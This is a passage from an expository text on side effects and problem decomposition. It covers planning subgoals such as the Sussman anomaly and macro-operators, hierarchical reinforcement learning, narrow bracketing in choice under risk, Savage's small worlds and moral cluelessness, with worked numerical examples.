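so that each variable is best at zero. Suppose that one variable is wrong by 1 and all the others are at zero. Correcting the error gains 1. But suppose the repair also disturbs n of the other variables by 0.1 each. Every disturbance costs 0.1² = 0.01, so the repair changes V by 1 − 0.01n. With n = 50 the agent gains 0.5, and with n = 200 it loses 1.

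The argument is right that every side effect does harm, but it would be wrong to conclude that the change as a whole must do harm. Halving every disturbance cuts the total harm from side effects to a quarter, so an agent should worry most about repairs that disturb many things or disturb a few by a large amount.

The same disturbance matters more away from the peak. If a variable is already a distance a from its best value, pushing it a further d away changes V by −2ad − d², and pushing it d back changes V by 2ad − d². With d = 0.1:

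| Distance from the best value | Pushed further away | Pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1 | −0.21 | +0.19 |
| 5 | −1.01 | +0.99 |

If the direction is random, the average effect is −0.01 in every row. So in this model, random side effects are no more harmful on average in a tuned system than in an untuned one, but in a tuned system their result is certain. Suppose a repair disturbs 100 variables by 0.1 each, in random directions. In the tuned system, the total loss is exactly 1. If each variable started 1 away from its best value, the total change would typically be between a loss of 3 and a gain of 1.

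A random change is less likely to help when there are many variables. In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher used a similar model to explain why most large mutations do harm. Suppose an organism lies at distance 1 from its best form and a mutation moves it 0.2 in a random direction. If the organism has three traits, the mutation brings it closer 45% of the time. If it has a thousand, the chance is less than one in a thousand, because almost every direction is then nearly at right angles to the one that leads to the best form. However, people seldom choose changes at random. A mechanic who knows which part has failed can improve that part directly, and only the side effects of her work are random.

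The model leaves out a more serious danger, that the supposed error may not be an error. Its variables contribute separately to V, whereas designers often use one imperfection to cancel another. In the eighteenth century the clockmaker John Harrison built pendulums from rods of brass and steel. A plain steel pendulum lengthens as it warms, and the clock loses about half a second a day for each degree. Brass expands more than steel, and Harrison arranged the rods so that the brass raised the weight by as much as the steel lowered it. A repairer who saw the brass rods' large expansion as a defect and replaced them with steel would make the clock run slow in summer.

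In symbols, this is V = −(x + y)² with x = 1 and y = −1. If the repairer sets x to 0, the local score −x² rises, while V falls from 0 to −1. This loss is not random, and working more carefully does not shrink it. She can guard against it by asking what purpose a strange feature might serve before removing it, or by trying the change where she can undo it.

The rest of a system may also have adapted to a part that was never well chosen. A family that lives in an inconvenient town may have found schools, friends and jobs there. Suppose the value of the whole is V = x − (y − x)², where x is the part, y is the rest of the system, and both start at 0. A higher x is better in itself, but V falls when x and y don't match. Raising x by 0.5 increases V by 0.25 even if y stays where it is. Raising x by 2 lowers V to −2 at first, but V rises to 2 once y has caught up. Small changes help immediately,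 while large ones help only if the rest can adapt and the agent can bear the loss until it does.

A feature may be suited to conditions that no longer exist. People who inherit one copy of the sickle-cell gene have considerable protection against severe malaria, while those who inherit two copies have a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, natural selection keeps the gene in the population. In a country without malaria, the gene still causes the disease, but its protection has no benefit.

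### What the present state reveals about its owner

When someone has arranged a place to suit herself, the arrangement is evidence of what she values. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) proposes that a robot could use this evidence to avoid harmful side effects that nobody told it about. Suppose a robot is told to cross a room, and the shortest path runs through a vase. Its orders don't mention the vase, but someone has been living in the room, and if she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

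In this method, the robot estimates how likely the present state would be under each set of preferences the person might have, by working through how someone with those preferences would have acted in the past. It then gives more weight to preferences that make the present state likely.

For example, suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to the owner caring about the vase. If she cares, she never breaks it, and if she doesn't, she has a 5% chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room. An indifferent owner has only a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of crossing 100 times without breaking the vase, so if it is still whole after 100 crossings, the probability that she cares is more than 99%. After a single crossing, an unbroken vase raises that probability only from 50% to about 51%.

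The inference is only as accurate as the robot's account of the past. The robot needs to know roughly how the room works, how long the person has been there, what it looked like when she arrived and what she could have changed. A vase on a high shelf would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival is almost no evidence of her preferences. A crack in the ceiling may have been there for years because repairs are expensive, and a robot that ignored the expense would wrongly conclude that she likes the crack.

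The robot must also know whose preferences shaped the state. The polluting monopoly makes exactly 5 units, the output that is best for everyone, but it would make 5 units whatever the damage downstream. If the chemical were harmless, the best output would be 10, and the firm would still make 5. An observer therefore can't infer from the firm's output that anyone weighed the damage.

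## When can a plan be solved one subgoal at a time?

An agent often divides a goal that takes several steps into subgoals and works on one at a time. The part being improved is then the current subgoal, and the rest of the problem includes the subgoals already achieved. A step towards one subgoal can undo another, so the agent has to choose the order carefully, and sometimes no order prevents this.

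### Three blocks on a table

The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in the early 1970s. Block C is on block A, and block B is next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot can move one block at a time, as long as nothing is on top of that block. The obvious subgoals are to put A on B and to put B on C.

| Subgoal tackled first | Moves | Total |
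|---|---|---|
| A on B | C to table, A to B, A to table, B to C, A to B | 5 |
| B on C | B to C, B to table, C to table, A to B, A to table, B to C, A to B | 7 |
| Neither (interleaved) | C to table, B to C, A to B | 3 |

If the robot starts by putting A on B, it can't move B onto C without taking A off again. If it starts by putting B on C, then A is at the bottom of a tower of three, and the robot has to take the tower apart to reach it. The three-move plan avoids both problems by switching between the subgoals. It frees A, which is a step towards putting A on B, then puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

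Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, described how the planning programs of the time handled this problem. STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute, produces the five-step plan and cannot find a shorter one. Sussman's program, HACKER, keeps a list of achieved subgoals and checks whether any action breaks one. It detects the conflict, tries the other order, and finds another conflict. It then allows the violation and produces the same plan as STRIPS.

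Tate's program, INTERPLAN, uses the conflict to choose what to try next. When it finds that clearing A would take B off C, it moves the task of clearing A to just before putting B on C, which gives the three-move plan.

The wrong order only wastes moves here, because the robot can always take a tower apart. Tate mentions a problem where the damage can be permanent: swapping the values of two registers in a computer. Suppose X holds 3 and Y holds 5. Copying Y into X achieves one subgoal but erases the only copy of the 3, so the other subgoal can no longer be achieved. A planner can go back and add a step that saves the 3 first, unless it carries out steps as soon as it chooses them.

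### Independent, serialisable and non-serialisable subgoals

Richard Korf, a computer scientist, sorted subgoals by how much they interfere with each other. Subgoals are independent if each action affects progress towards only one of them. An agent can then solve them separately, in any order, and join the plans end to end.

Solving independent subgoals one at a time greatly reduces the search. *Merging Separately Generated Plans with Restricted Interactions* (Yang, Nau and Hendler, 1992) reports Korf's result that it divides both the number of choices at each step and the number of steps by the number of subgoals. Suppose a technician has to set three dials, each with its own four buttons, and each dial needs two presses. If she plans all six presses together, she has 12 buttons to choose from at each press, which gives 12⁶, or nearly 3 million, possible sequences. If she sets one dial at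 a time, each dial has only 4² = 16 possible sequences, for a total of 48.

Subgoals are serialisable if the agent can achieve them in some order without undoing any it has already achieved. For example, a decorator who paints the ceiling before she varnishes the floor never has to redo either. In the opposite order, paint may drip on the new varnish. Serialisable subgoals save less search than independent ones, but the agent can still ignore any action that would undo a finished subgoal.

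Subgoals are non-serialisable if there is no order in which they can be achieved one at a time without undoing earlier ones. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, gives the example of Rubik's Cube. Once some pieces are in place, a player generally has to move them again to place the others, and every published solution Korf knew of did this.

Whether subgoals are serialisable depends partly on how the agent divides the goal. Korf points out that the conflict in the blocks problem comes from the choice of subgoals. If we add the subgoal of putting C on the table, the robot can build the tower from the bottom up by doing that first, then putting B on C, then A on B. These are the same three moves as in the interleaved plan, but each now completes a subgoal without undoing an earlier one.

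How the agent achieves a subgoal also matters. A thesis, *An Analysis of Conjunctive Goal Planning*, treats a problem's possible states as points in a graph and links states that are one action apart. It assumes that there are finitely many states and that every action is reversible. The states in which a given subgoal holds may form several disconnected pieces, and the agent has to achieve the subgoal in a piece that contains a final goal state.

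We can check this on the three blocks. B is on C in only three arrangements:

1. B is on C, C is on the table, and A is on the table.
2. B is on C, C is on the table, and A is on B, which is the goal.
3. B is on C, and C is on A.

The robot can get from the first arrangement to the goal by moving A, which leaves B on C. If it puts B straight onto C, it ends up in the third arrangement and has to take B off again before it can do anything else. If it moves C to the table before putting B on C, it ends up in the first arrangement.

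Putting A on B first cannot work, however the robot does it. If A is on B but the goal has not been reached, the robot still has to move B, which means taking A off.

### The same subgoals with a different planner

Barrett and Weld pointed out in 1994 that the difficulty of a set of subgoals also depends on the planner. Suppose a rocket has to take two packages to the moon and has fuel for only one flight. One planner can add steps only at the end of its plan. For the first package, it plans to load the package, fly and unload. It can't extend this plan to the second package, because by then the rocket has left. Another planner can insert steps anywhere, so it can solve the subgoals one at a time by adding a step to load the second package before the flight and another to unload it afterwards.

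Inserting steps also solves the Sussman anomaly. The natural plan for getting A onto B is to move C to the table and then move A onto B. If the planner inserts "move B onto C" between these two moves, it gets the three-move plan without discarding either move.

Barrett and Weld call subgoals trivially serialisable for a planner if it can solve them in any order without ever undoing earlier work. More subgoals are trivially serialisable for a planner that delays ordering its steps, but that planner has to check each new step against every position where other steps might go. So it makes sense to choose the planner that fixes the order earliest, among those for which the subgoals are still trivially serialisable.

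Much of the difficulty of planning seems to come from interactions between subgoals. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, by Lipovetzky and Geffner, shows that many standard test problems are provably easy when the goal is a single fact, such as a package being in a particular place. Even a search with no guidance about where the goal lies solves them in time that grows only as a low power of the problem's size. For goals that combine several facts, Lipovetzky and Geffner use the same search to split the goal into a series of subgoals and to solve each one.

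However, a plan that achieves every subgoal without undoing any may still be wasteful. Yang and colleagues give the example of a man who lives a mile from a bakery and a mile from a dairy, with the two shops 1.5 miles apart. If he follows the best plan for bread and then the best plan for milk, returning home in between, he drives four miles, but going directly from one shop to the other would reduce the trip to 3.5 miles.

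Merging the best separate plans may not be enough either because, as Yang and colleagues note, the best plan for one goal is not always part of the best plan for all of them. Suppose a supermarket 1.5 miles away sells both bread and milk. The round trip is three miles, which is longer than the two-mile trip to the specialist shop for either item alone, but it is the shortest way to get both. A planner that kept only the best plan for each item would miss this trip.

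### Breaking a subgoal and restoring it

Rubik's Cube is hard partly because the obvious local measures of progress don't help. Korf tested four of them, including the number of pieces in the correct position and orientation, on the smaller 2×2×2 cube, which has about 3.7 million states. He found no useful relation between any of these scores and the number of moves needed to solve the cube. The states that scored closest to solved needed more moves than the average state. A player who only made twists that raised such a score would soon get stuck.

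Korf's remedy is a macro-operator, a fixed sequence of moves that the agent treats as a single move. A useful macro may break earlier subgoals along the way, but by the end it restores them all and achieves one more. If the agent looks only at the state after each macro, non-serialisable subgoals become serialisable.

One example is the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame with one empty square. Suppose tiles 1 and 2 are in place at the top left, the empty square is in the centre, and tile 3 is at the bottom of the middle column. One of Korf's macros brings tile 3 to the top right in 12 moves. The first five moves shift tiles 1 and 2 out of place, but by the end both are back and the centre is empty again.

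The player needs one macro for each place where the next tile might be. A short table can cover a very large problem because the number of macros is the sum of these possibilities over the tiles, while the number of states is a product. For the Eight Puzzle, 35 macros cover all 181,440 states. For the ordinary Rubik's Cube, with about 4 × 10¹⁹ states, Korf's program needs 238 macros, none longer than 14 moves.

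Macros produce longer solutions. On the small cube, they take 27 moves on average, although the average state is fewer than nine moves from the goal. Korf proves that a macro solution is never longer than the length of the shortest possible solution times the number of subgoals.

For a table of macros to work, Korf requires an order of the variables in which the effect of each move on any variable depends only on that variable and the ones before it. In the Eight Puzzle, the variables are the positions of the tiles and of the empty square. Whether a tile moves depends on where the empty square is, so the empty square has to come first. The tiles can then follow in any order. This resembles the one-way separability of the car maker's engines and tyres.

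Macros also change what an agent should check. An agent that must never make anything worse, even temporarily, cannot solve the cube. If the rule applies only at the end of each macro, the agent can do temporary damage, but it has to be sure that it can finish. A player who stops halfway through a macro only loses time, but a surgeon who stops halfway through an operation may leave the patient worse off than before.

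### Effects that the planner's model leaves out

When a planner concludes that a macro has restored everything, it relies on its description of each action. In STRIPS, a state is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, an add list of facts that it makes true, and a delete list of facts that it makes false. The planner works out the result as

new state = (old state − delete list) ∪ add list

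For example, moving A from the table onto B adds "A is on B" and deletes "A is on the table" and "B is clear". Every other fact stays the same. The STRIPS assumption is that an action changes only what its description lists.

The STRIPS assumption is a practical answer to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A planner that reasons by logic needs to be told what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. With 100 actions, 1,000 facts and five changes per action, this would require 99,500 separate statements that a given action does not affect a given fact. The STRIPS assumption replaces them with the single rule that an action changes only the facts listed in its effects.

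The rule works only if the lists are complete, and indirect effects make them hard to complete. Suppose a robot carries a tray with a cup on it from the kitchen to the hall, but its description of the action lists only the tray's movement. The robot will look for the cup in the kitchen. Working out such indirect effects is called the ramification problem. An engineer can add a rule that things on a tray move with it, but she then needs another rule for a cup that falls off, and another for how the fall affects the carpet.

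In terms of the chain rule for the whole value, the STRIPS assumption sets y′(x) to zero for every fact that is not on the lists. If the only listed effect of sealing a window is that the draught stops, a planner can validly prove that sealing leaves the damp unchanged, even though the house gets damp. Similarly, a cleaner might move the furniture out of a room, wax the floor and put everything back. If her model records only where the furniture stands, this macro counts as restoring everything, even if she has scratched the table.

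A better layout can make omissions easier to find, though it can't rule them out. Lansky's *Localization vs. Abstraction* describes two planners that list, under each fact, what could change it, instead of listing each action's effects. The entry for "B is clear", for instance, includes picking up any block that is on B. A householder who used this layout would have to ask what could make her house damp, which seems more likely to reveal the link to sealing than asking what sealing does.

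### Plans made at several levels

A problem can also be divided by level of detail. The agent makes a rough plan that ignores small difficulties, then works out the details of each step. A traveller might decide to take a ferry to an island and drive to a cottage, and leave the tickets for later. If she then finds that the ferry doesn't carry cars, the hours she spent on the rest of the plan may be wasted.

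Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang gave a condition under which an agent planning through a hierarchy of levels never has to go back to a higher level and choose again. The condition, called the downward refinement property, is that whenever a problem has a detailed solution, the agent can fill in the details of any abstract solution without changing its abstract steps.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle can be solved one subgoal at a time. A player must move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, she can first plan for only the largest, which needs a single move. Adding the middle disc gives a plan of three moves, and adding the smallest gives seven. She can always extend the plan to the next disc because larger discs never block smaller ones, so she can move the smaller ones out of the way.

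Most plans are less reliable. If an abstract plan has ten steps and the agent has an independent 90% chance of filling in each one, it can fill in the whole plan only about 35% of the time.

The property also doesn't guarantee that the resulting plan is efficient. For example, the abstract plan for the largest disc could move it to the middle peg and then to the last one. This plan can also be refined, but the result takes 11 moves instead of seven. An agent that accepts the first abstract plan it finds is therefore guaranteed to reach the goal, but it may take more moves than necessary.

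Researchers have looked for hierarchies in which work at a lower level never disturbs what a higher level has established. Lansky warns that this can be hard to achieve in real problems, and that a method that has to merge interacting levels may be left with few. She prefers to divide a problem into regions that may overlap. In her example, an electrician and a plumber each have a region of a building site, and one wall belongs to both. When the plan for the shared wall changes, the planner checks it against the rules of both trades. If only the plumber uses a wall, the planner can change the plan for it without checking the electrician's rules.

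In tests on a building problem, the best division into regions cut the search effort by more than half. Larger overlaps reduced the benefit because the planner had to do more work to keep the regional plans consistent. The planner does not check the boundaries, and Lansky makes the person who describes the problem responsible for ensuring that each rule covers everything it applies to. If a pipe in the plumber's own wall runs next to a cable and nobody has recorded it, neither regional plan will reflect it.

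### The nearest door

Even when every subtask succeeds, the way an agent completes one can make the next more expensive. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal elsewhere in the building. The room has two doors:

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Far | 4 | 3 | 7 |

If the subtask is just to leave the room in as few steps as possible, the robot takes the near door. It then follows the shortest route from there, which takes 12 steps. Its whole journey is twice as long as necessary, even though it completed each subtask in the fewest possible steps.

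In a 2000 paper on reinforcement learning with a hierarchy of subtasks, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich distinguished two kinds of optimal policy. A policy is recursively optimal if it does each subtask in the best way for that subtask alone, given how the agent does the smaller subtasks within it. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it is the best policy the hierarchy allows. Here, the 14-step route is recursively optimal and the 7-step route is hierarchically optimal.

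Hierarchical optimality is still relative to the hierarchy. If the robot could reach the goal in five steps by climbing out of a window, but its designer gave it no subtask that uses windows, the best plan the hierarchy allows would still take seven steps.

The designer can correct the robot's choice of door by adding a reward that depends on which door it uses. Suppose she gives it a penalty of 12 for leaving by the near door and 3 for leaving by the far one, in addition to the penalty of 1 for each step. The total penalty is then 14 for the near door and 7 for the far door, so the robot chooses the far door while still planning only within the room. Dietterich calls this extra reward a pseudo-reward, because it guides the learning of a subtask but isn't part of the real task. It accounts for how the final state of a subtask affects the rest of the task, much as a shadow price accounts for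 how one part's use of a shared resource affects the other parts.

To set these charges exactly, the designer has to know how far each door is from the goal, so she has to solve the rest of the problem first. Often she can use less information. The robot has to leave by one of the doors, so only the difference between the charges affects its choice. From the robot's starting point, any bonus of more than 2 for the far door is enough to make it choose that door.

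But a bonus that works from one starting point may fail from another. Suppose the doors are 6 steps apart and the robot starts at the near door. The far door is still better, taking 6 + 3 = 9 steps instead of 12, but a bonus of 3 is too small to make the robot cross the room. A bonus of more than 6 works from every starting point, because the far door is never more than 6 steps further away than the near one. So the designer only needs to know that the far door saves more than 6 steps after the exit, not that it saves exactly 9.

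Rough estimates are also enough to limit the loss. If the designer's estimate of the remaining distance from each door is off by at most e steps, the robot's route is at most 2e steps longer than the best one. In the worst case, she overestimates the distance from the best door by e and underestimates the distance from the other by e. If each estimate is within one step, the robot takes at most two extra steps, so its choice of door is safe in the looser sense.

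The charges have to change when the rest of the problem changes. Suppose building work lengthens the route from the far door to 20 steps. With the old charges, the robot still takes the far door and walks 24 steps, but with no charges it would take the near door and walk 14. Different goals also need different charges, which is why Dietterich defends recursive optimality even though the overall plan can be worse. An agent that learns to leave a room without regard to what comes next can use the same skill for every goal, while one that learns the best exit for a particular goal may have to learn a new exit when the goal changes.

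The reward also has to cover everything about the exit that affects later subtasks. A robot that runs to the far door may arrive with too little battery for the last three steps. If the designer rewards only the choice of door, the robot has no reason to save power, so she has to either include the remaining battery in the reward or separately limit how much the robot may use in the room.

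## When can one decision be taken apart from the others?

The robot that took the nearest door ignored a later stage of its own task. People also ignore decisions that are right in front of them. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave people two decisions at once:

1. Choose between (A) a sure gain of 240 and (B) a 25% chance of gaining 1,000.
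2. Choose between (C) a sure loss of 750 and (D) a 75% chance of losing 1,000.

The most popular pair was A and D. Adding up the results shows what is wrong with it:

| Pair | With a 25% chance | With a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | +240 | −760 |
| B and C | +250 | −750 |

B and C together offer the same odds as A and D, with 10 more in each outcome. The gambles in B and D depend on separate draws, so A and D may still come out ahead by luck. But B and C give a person at least as good a chance of reaching any amount she hopes to end up with. Economists say that B and C *dominate* A and D, and nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose a dominated pair.

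Each choice looks reasonable by itself. Many people are cautious about gains, so they take a sure 240 over a gamble worth 250 on average. Many also take risks to avoid a sure loss, so they prefer D to C. The mistake comes from narrow bracketing, which means making each decision as if the others did not exist.

In the original experiment, 73% of participants chose A and D when the stakes were large and imaginary, and 60% did so when the stakes were small and real. The economists Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London, and in a survey of the general American population. Some participants saw the two decisions separately, as above, while others chose directly among the four combined gambles.

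| Setting | Presentation | People | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, up to £10, paid | Separate | 53 | 28% |
| London, up to £10, imaginary | Separate | 44 | 34% |
| London, up to £1,000, imaginary | Separate | 48 | 54% |
| London, up to £10, paid | Combined | 45 | 0% |
| US survey, up to $1,000, imaginary | Separate | 88 | 66% |
| US survey, up to $1,000, imaginary | Combined | 86 | 6% |

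Real payment made little difference, but showing people the combined gambles almost eliminated the mistake. The experimenters told the London participants a day in advance that they would receive £22 for coming, so that they might already think of the money as theirs and feel the losses as real.

Narrow bracketing does not explain every dominated choice. In another problem from the survey, 29% of people chose the dominated pair even when they saw the combined gambles, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation. They estimate that about 89% of the survey's participants bracketed narrowly, but this assumes everyone has the same attitude to risk. A more robust result comes from two groups that faced the same 16 combinations of options, divided into decisions in different ways. At most a third of their choices could have come from people who considered all the decisions together,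 whatever their attitudes to risk. Education and skill at mathematics made no significant difference.

### Who can make a dominated choice?

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that almost any narrow bracketer will choose a dominated pair of options if she faces the right two decisions. Her risk premium for a lottery is its average prize minus the sure amount she values as much as the lottery, or what she would give up to avoid the risk. If adding the same sum to every prize changes her risk premium by more than δ, then there are two independent decisions, each with two options, in which she picks a pair that is worse by δ than another pair she could have had.

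For example, suppose a woman values an even chance of £0 or £100 at £40, and an even chance of £1,000 or £1,100 at £1,045. Her risk premium is £10 for the small prizes and £5 for the large ones.

1. Offered £41 or the lottery with small prizes, she takes the £41.
2. Offered £1,044 or the lottery with large prizes, she takes the lottery.
3. In total she gets £1,041 or £1,141, with equal chances.
4. The opposite choices would have given her £1,044 or £1,144, also with equal chances.

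She runs the same risk either way but ends up £3 poorer. The loss could approach £5 if the offers were closer to her certainty equivalents. In effect, she has two prices for avoiding the same risk and pays the higher one. A cook who bought oven time at 10 points an hour while another cook sold it at 5 would make a similar mistake.

The proof assumes only that she can rank any two lotteries, prefers more money to less and has a certainty equivalent for every lottery. It does not require the switch from caution to risk-seeking seen in Tversky and Kahneman's problem. Rabin and Weizsäcker also show that people who maximise a smooth utility function can make a dominated choice even if they give only a little weight to each decision on its own.

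The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not how often people meet them. With the preferences that Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated from the survey, a typical narrow bracketer could lose about $183 in a single pair, but only if someone designed the pair to cause that loss. But a person makes many decisions, and if her combined choices in just one pair are dominated, so are her choices as a whole. She can also lose by narrow bracketing without choosing anything dominated, if she takes more or less risk overall than she would like.

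### The exception

The exception is a person whose risk premium stays the same when every prize rises by the same sum. Among people who maximise expected utility, she must be either indifferent to risk or have a constant attitude to it. A cautious person of this kind has what economists call constant absolute risk aversion, and her utility function is

u(w) = −e^(−aw)

Here w is her wealth and a, which is positive, measures how cautious she is. Suppose that w = x + y, where x comes from the decision in front of her and y from everything else. If x and y are independent, then

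E[u(x + y)] = −E[e^(−ax)] · E[e^(−ay)]

The exponential function turns the sum x + y into the product of a factor for x and a factor for y. Because x and y are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages. The average factor for y is positive and stays the same whichever gamble she chooses, so she can rank gambles by the average factor for x alone and ignore her other risks.

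Taking logarithms shows that the certainty equivalent of x + y is the certainty equivalent of x plus that of y. She can therefore tell how much each decision is worth, as well as which option is better, without looking at the others.

However, few people would want these preferences. If a is 0.01 per pound, she turns down an even chance of losing £100 or winning £1 million, however rich she is. If a is 0.0001, she accepts that bet, but she would pay only about 50p to avoid an even chance of winning or losing £100. According to Rabin and Weizsäcker, economists widely agree that other preferences fit people's behaviour better. They add that every estimate of people's preferences depends on what the economist assumes about bracketing.

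### Bets on the same coin

A narrow bracketer, who judges each choice on its own, can still choose badly when her risks are linked, even if she has constant absolute risk aversion. Suppose her coefficient of risk aversion, a, is 0.01, and she already has a stake that pays her £100 if a fair coin lands heads and costs her £100 if it lands tails. Someone offers her a bet that wins £90 or loses £100 with equal chances.

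| What she holds | Possible results (£) | Certainty equivalent (£) |
|---|---|---|
| The bet alone | +90, −100 | −44.6 |
| The stake alone | +100, −100 | −43.4 |
| The stake, and the bet on another coin | +190, 0, −10, −200 | −88.0 |
| The stake, and the bet on tails of the same coin | 0, −10 | −5.1 |

The bet loses £5 on average. If it depends on another coin, she should refuse it whether or not she has the stake. But if it pays out when her stake loses, she should take it, because it removes nearly all of her risk. Similarly, a fire insurance policy judged alone is a gamble that loses money on average, but it pays out when the householder has lost her house.

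The theorem also applies more widely when risks are correlated. Rabin and Weizsäcker restate a result of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti to show that any narrow bracketer who is not indifferent to risk can end up with a dominated combination if some of her gambles are correlated. Suppose the same woman, now without a stake, can bet on heads, tails or both in one coin toss, and each bet wins £110 or loses £100. She refuses each bet because its certainty equivalent is about −£42, even though taking both would have given her £10 for certain.

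So with constant absolute risk aversion, the only thing she needs to know about her other risks is whether they depend on the same events as the bet. Other risk-averse people usually also need to know how large those risks are.

### Savage's small worlds

Nobody can list all the risks and future decisions that might bear on a choice. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed this difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which set out the modern theory of subjective expected utility. If his theory were taken literally, a person would make only one decision in her life, choosing a complete plan for every situation she might face. Savage thought this absurd as practical advice, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. In practice, people work with what he called small worlds.

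A small world is a simplified description of a larger one. Each of its states groups together many detailed states, and each of its consequences leaves out further uncertainty. In Savage's example, a man named Jones is deciding whether to buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his money. The value of the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and the value of the money depends on illness in the family and on inflation, but the small world treats all three options as certain.

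The small problem gives the same answer as the large one if each consequence is worth the same on average however it comes about. In symbols, let s be a state of the small world and c the consequence of an act in that state. The condition is

E[U | act, s] = u(c)

for every act and state that lead to c, where U is utility in the large world. The expected utility of an act in the large world is the sum of P(s) · E[U | act, s] over the states, which then equals the sum of P(s) · u(c). That is its expected utility in the small world, so the two problems rank every act in the same order.

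Inflation shows how the condition can fail. Suppose a woman thinks that prices are as likely to double as to stay the same. She would rather win £100 if prices stay the same than if they double, because it would buy twice as much. If we treat £100 as one fixed consequence, her bets make it look as though she gives stable prices a probability of two thirds. All her bets for money fit this figure, so we can't detect the mistake from within the small world.

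The mistake matters when she uses the probability for another decision. Suppose she can choose either 60 tins of food if prices stay the same or 100 tins if they double. If she thinks the probability that prices stay the same is two thirds, she expects 40 tins from the first option and about 33 from the second, so she takes the first. The true probability is a half, which gives 30 tins for the first and 50 for the second, so she should have taken the second.

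Savage called a small world of this kind a pseudo-microcosm. It satisfies his rules for consistent choice but gives the wrong probabilities. He thought people were unlikely to be misled by one, but he could not find a usable test to distinguish it from a sound small world, and he regarded this as a reason for caution. Checking the condition requires knowledge of the large world, which the small one was meant to make unnecessary. He also doubted that there were any complete and precise rules for choosing small worlds, and thought the choice might depend on judgement and experience.

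Economists who measure attitudes to risk have the same problem. A common measure, relative risk aversion, is wealth multiplied by *a*. If *a* is 0.01 in an experiment, the measure is 0.2 if wealth means the £20 someone earns there, and 10,000 if it means lifetime wealth of £1 million. Rabin and Weizsäcker suggest linking the definition of wealth to the set of decisions people have in mind.

### Consequences nobody can foresee

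Savage's Jones could name the uncertainties he left out, but nobody can name most of an action's consequences. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that this is a serious problem for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on how good its consequences are. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, thinks the problem affects any moral theory that gives consequences some weight.

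Greaves gives the example of a person who stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of them, and then other people they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child. Stopping to help therefore causes everything that this child does and prevents everything that the other child would have done. These effects do not fade, because the children have descendants and affect who else is born. In total, the effects almost certainly matter much more than the benefit to the old lady, and nobody can tell whether they are good or bad on balance.

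Greaves points out that many unknown effects, some good and some bad, don't simply cancel out. If there are n independent effects, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of n. Suppose an action has a foreseeable benefit of 10 and 10,000 such effects. The unknown effects typically total about 100 in one direction or the other, so the action has only about a 54% chance of turning out better than doing nothing. With a million effects, the chance is just over 50%.

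The reply works better for expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If a person gives both stories in each pair the same probability, the unknown effects don't change the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. The person can then decide by the benefit of 10, even with little idea which action will turn out better.

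Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the principle that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If someone is about to take a book from an unfamiliar shelf, we might give "red" and "not red" a probability of one half each, or we might give each of ten colours, including red, a probability of one tenth.

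Greaves answers that this refutes the principle only if it is meant to apply to every way of dividing up the possibilities. Without any such reasoning, people would have no basis for a view on how an unfamiliar coin will land, or for trusting the statistics behind their doctor's advice. She admits that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle holds. But her reply seems right in the old lady's case, because swapping the two actions turns each story into its mirror image, and no other way of pairing the stories looks as natural.

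Greaves calls these cases simple. In complex cases, the agent has some reason to think that the unforeseen effects favour one option, some reason to think that they favour the other, and no clear way to weigh the reasons. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out bed nets. Charity evaluators mainly count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Outside funding may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments are about different things, so no symmetry justifies giving them equal weight.

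One way to describe a person in this position is to give her a range of probabilities instead of a single number. She is clueless about two options if one has the higher expected value at some points in the range and the other does at other points.

### Setting aside what one is clueless about

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose that an agent should set aside the consequences she is clueless about and decide based on the rest. They call this bracketing. It differs from narrow bracketing because the agent leaves out effects rather than other decisions, and does so deliberately.

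They illustrate it with a donor who can support either the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, or Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The bed nets are worth 10 to a child whose life they save, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. The future is worth −100 if the world runs out of resources and 50 if it does not. Suppose the chance of running out is 30% if she supports Make-A-Wish and between 20% and 80% if she supports the bed nets.

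| | Two children | The future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 | −70 to 20 | −60 to 30 |
| Make-A-Wish | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The totals do not determine which option is better, because 6 lies inside the range from −60 to 30. If the donor sets the future aside, the bed nets are better by 10 to 1. Kollin and colleagues think we are generally more clueless about the distant future than the near future, so bracketing favours helping people now over trying to improve the far future.

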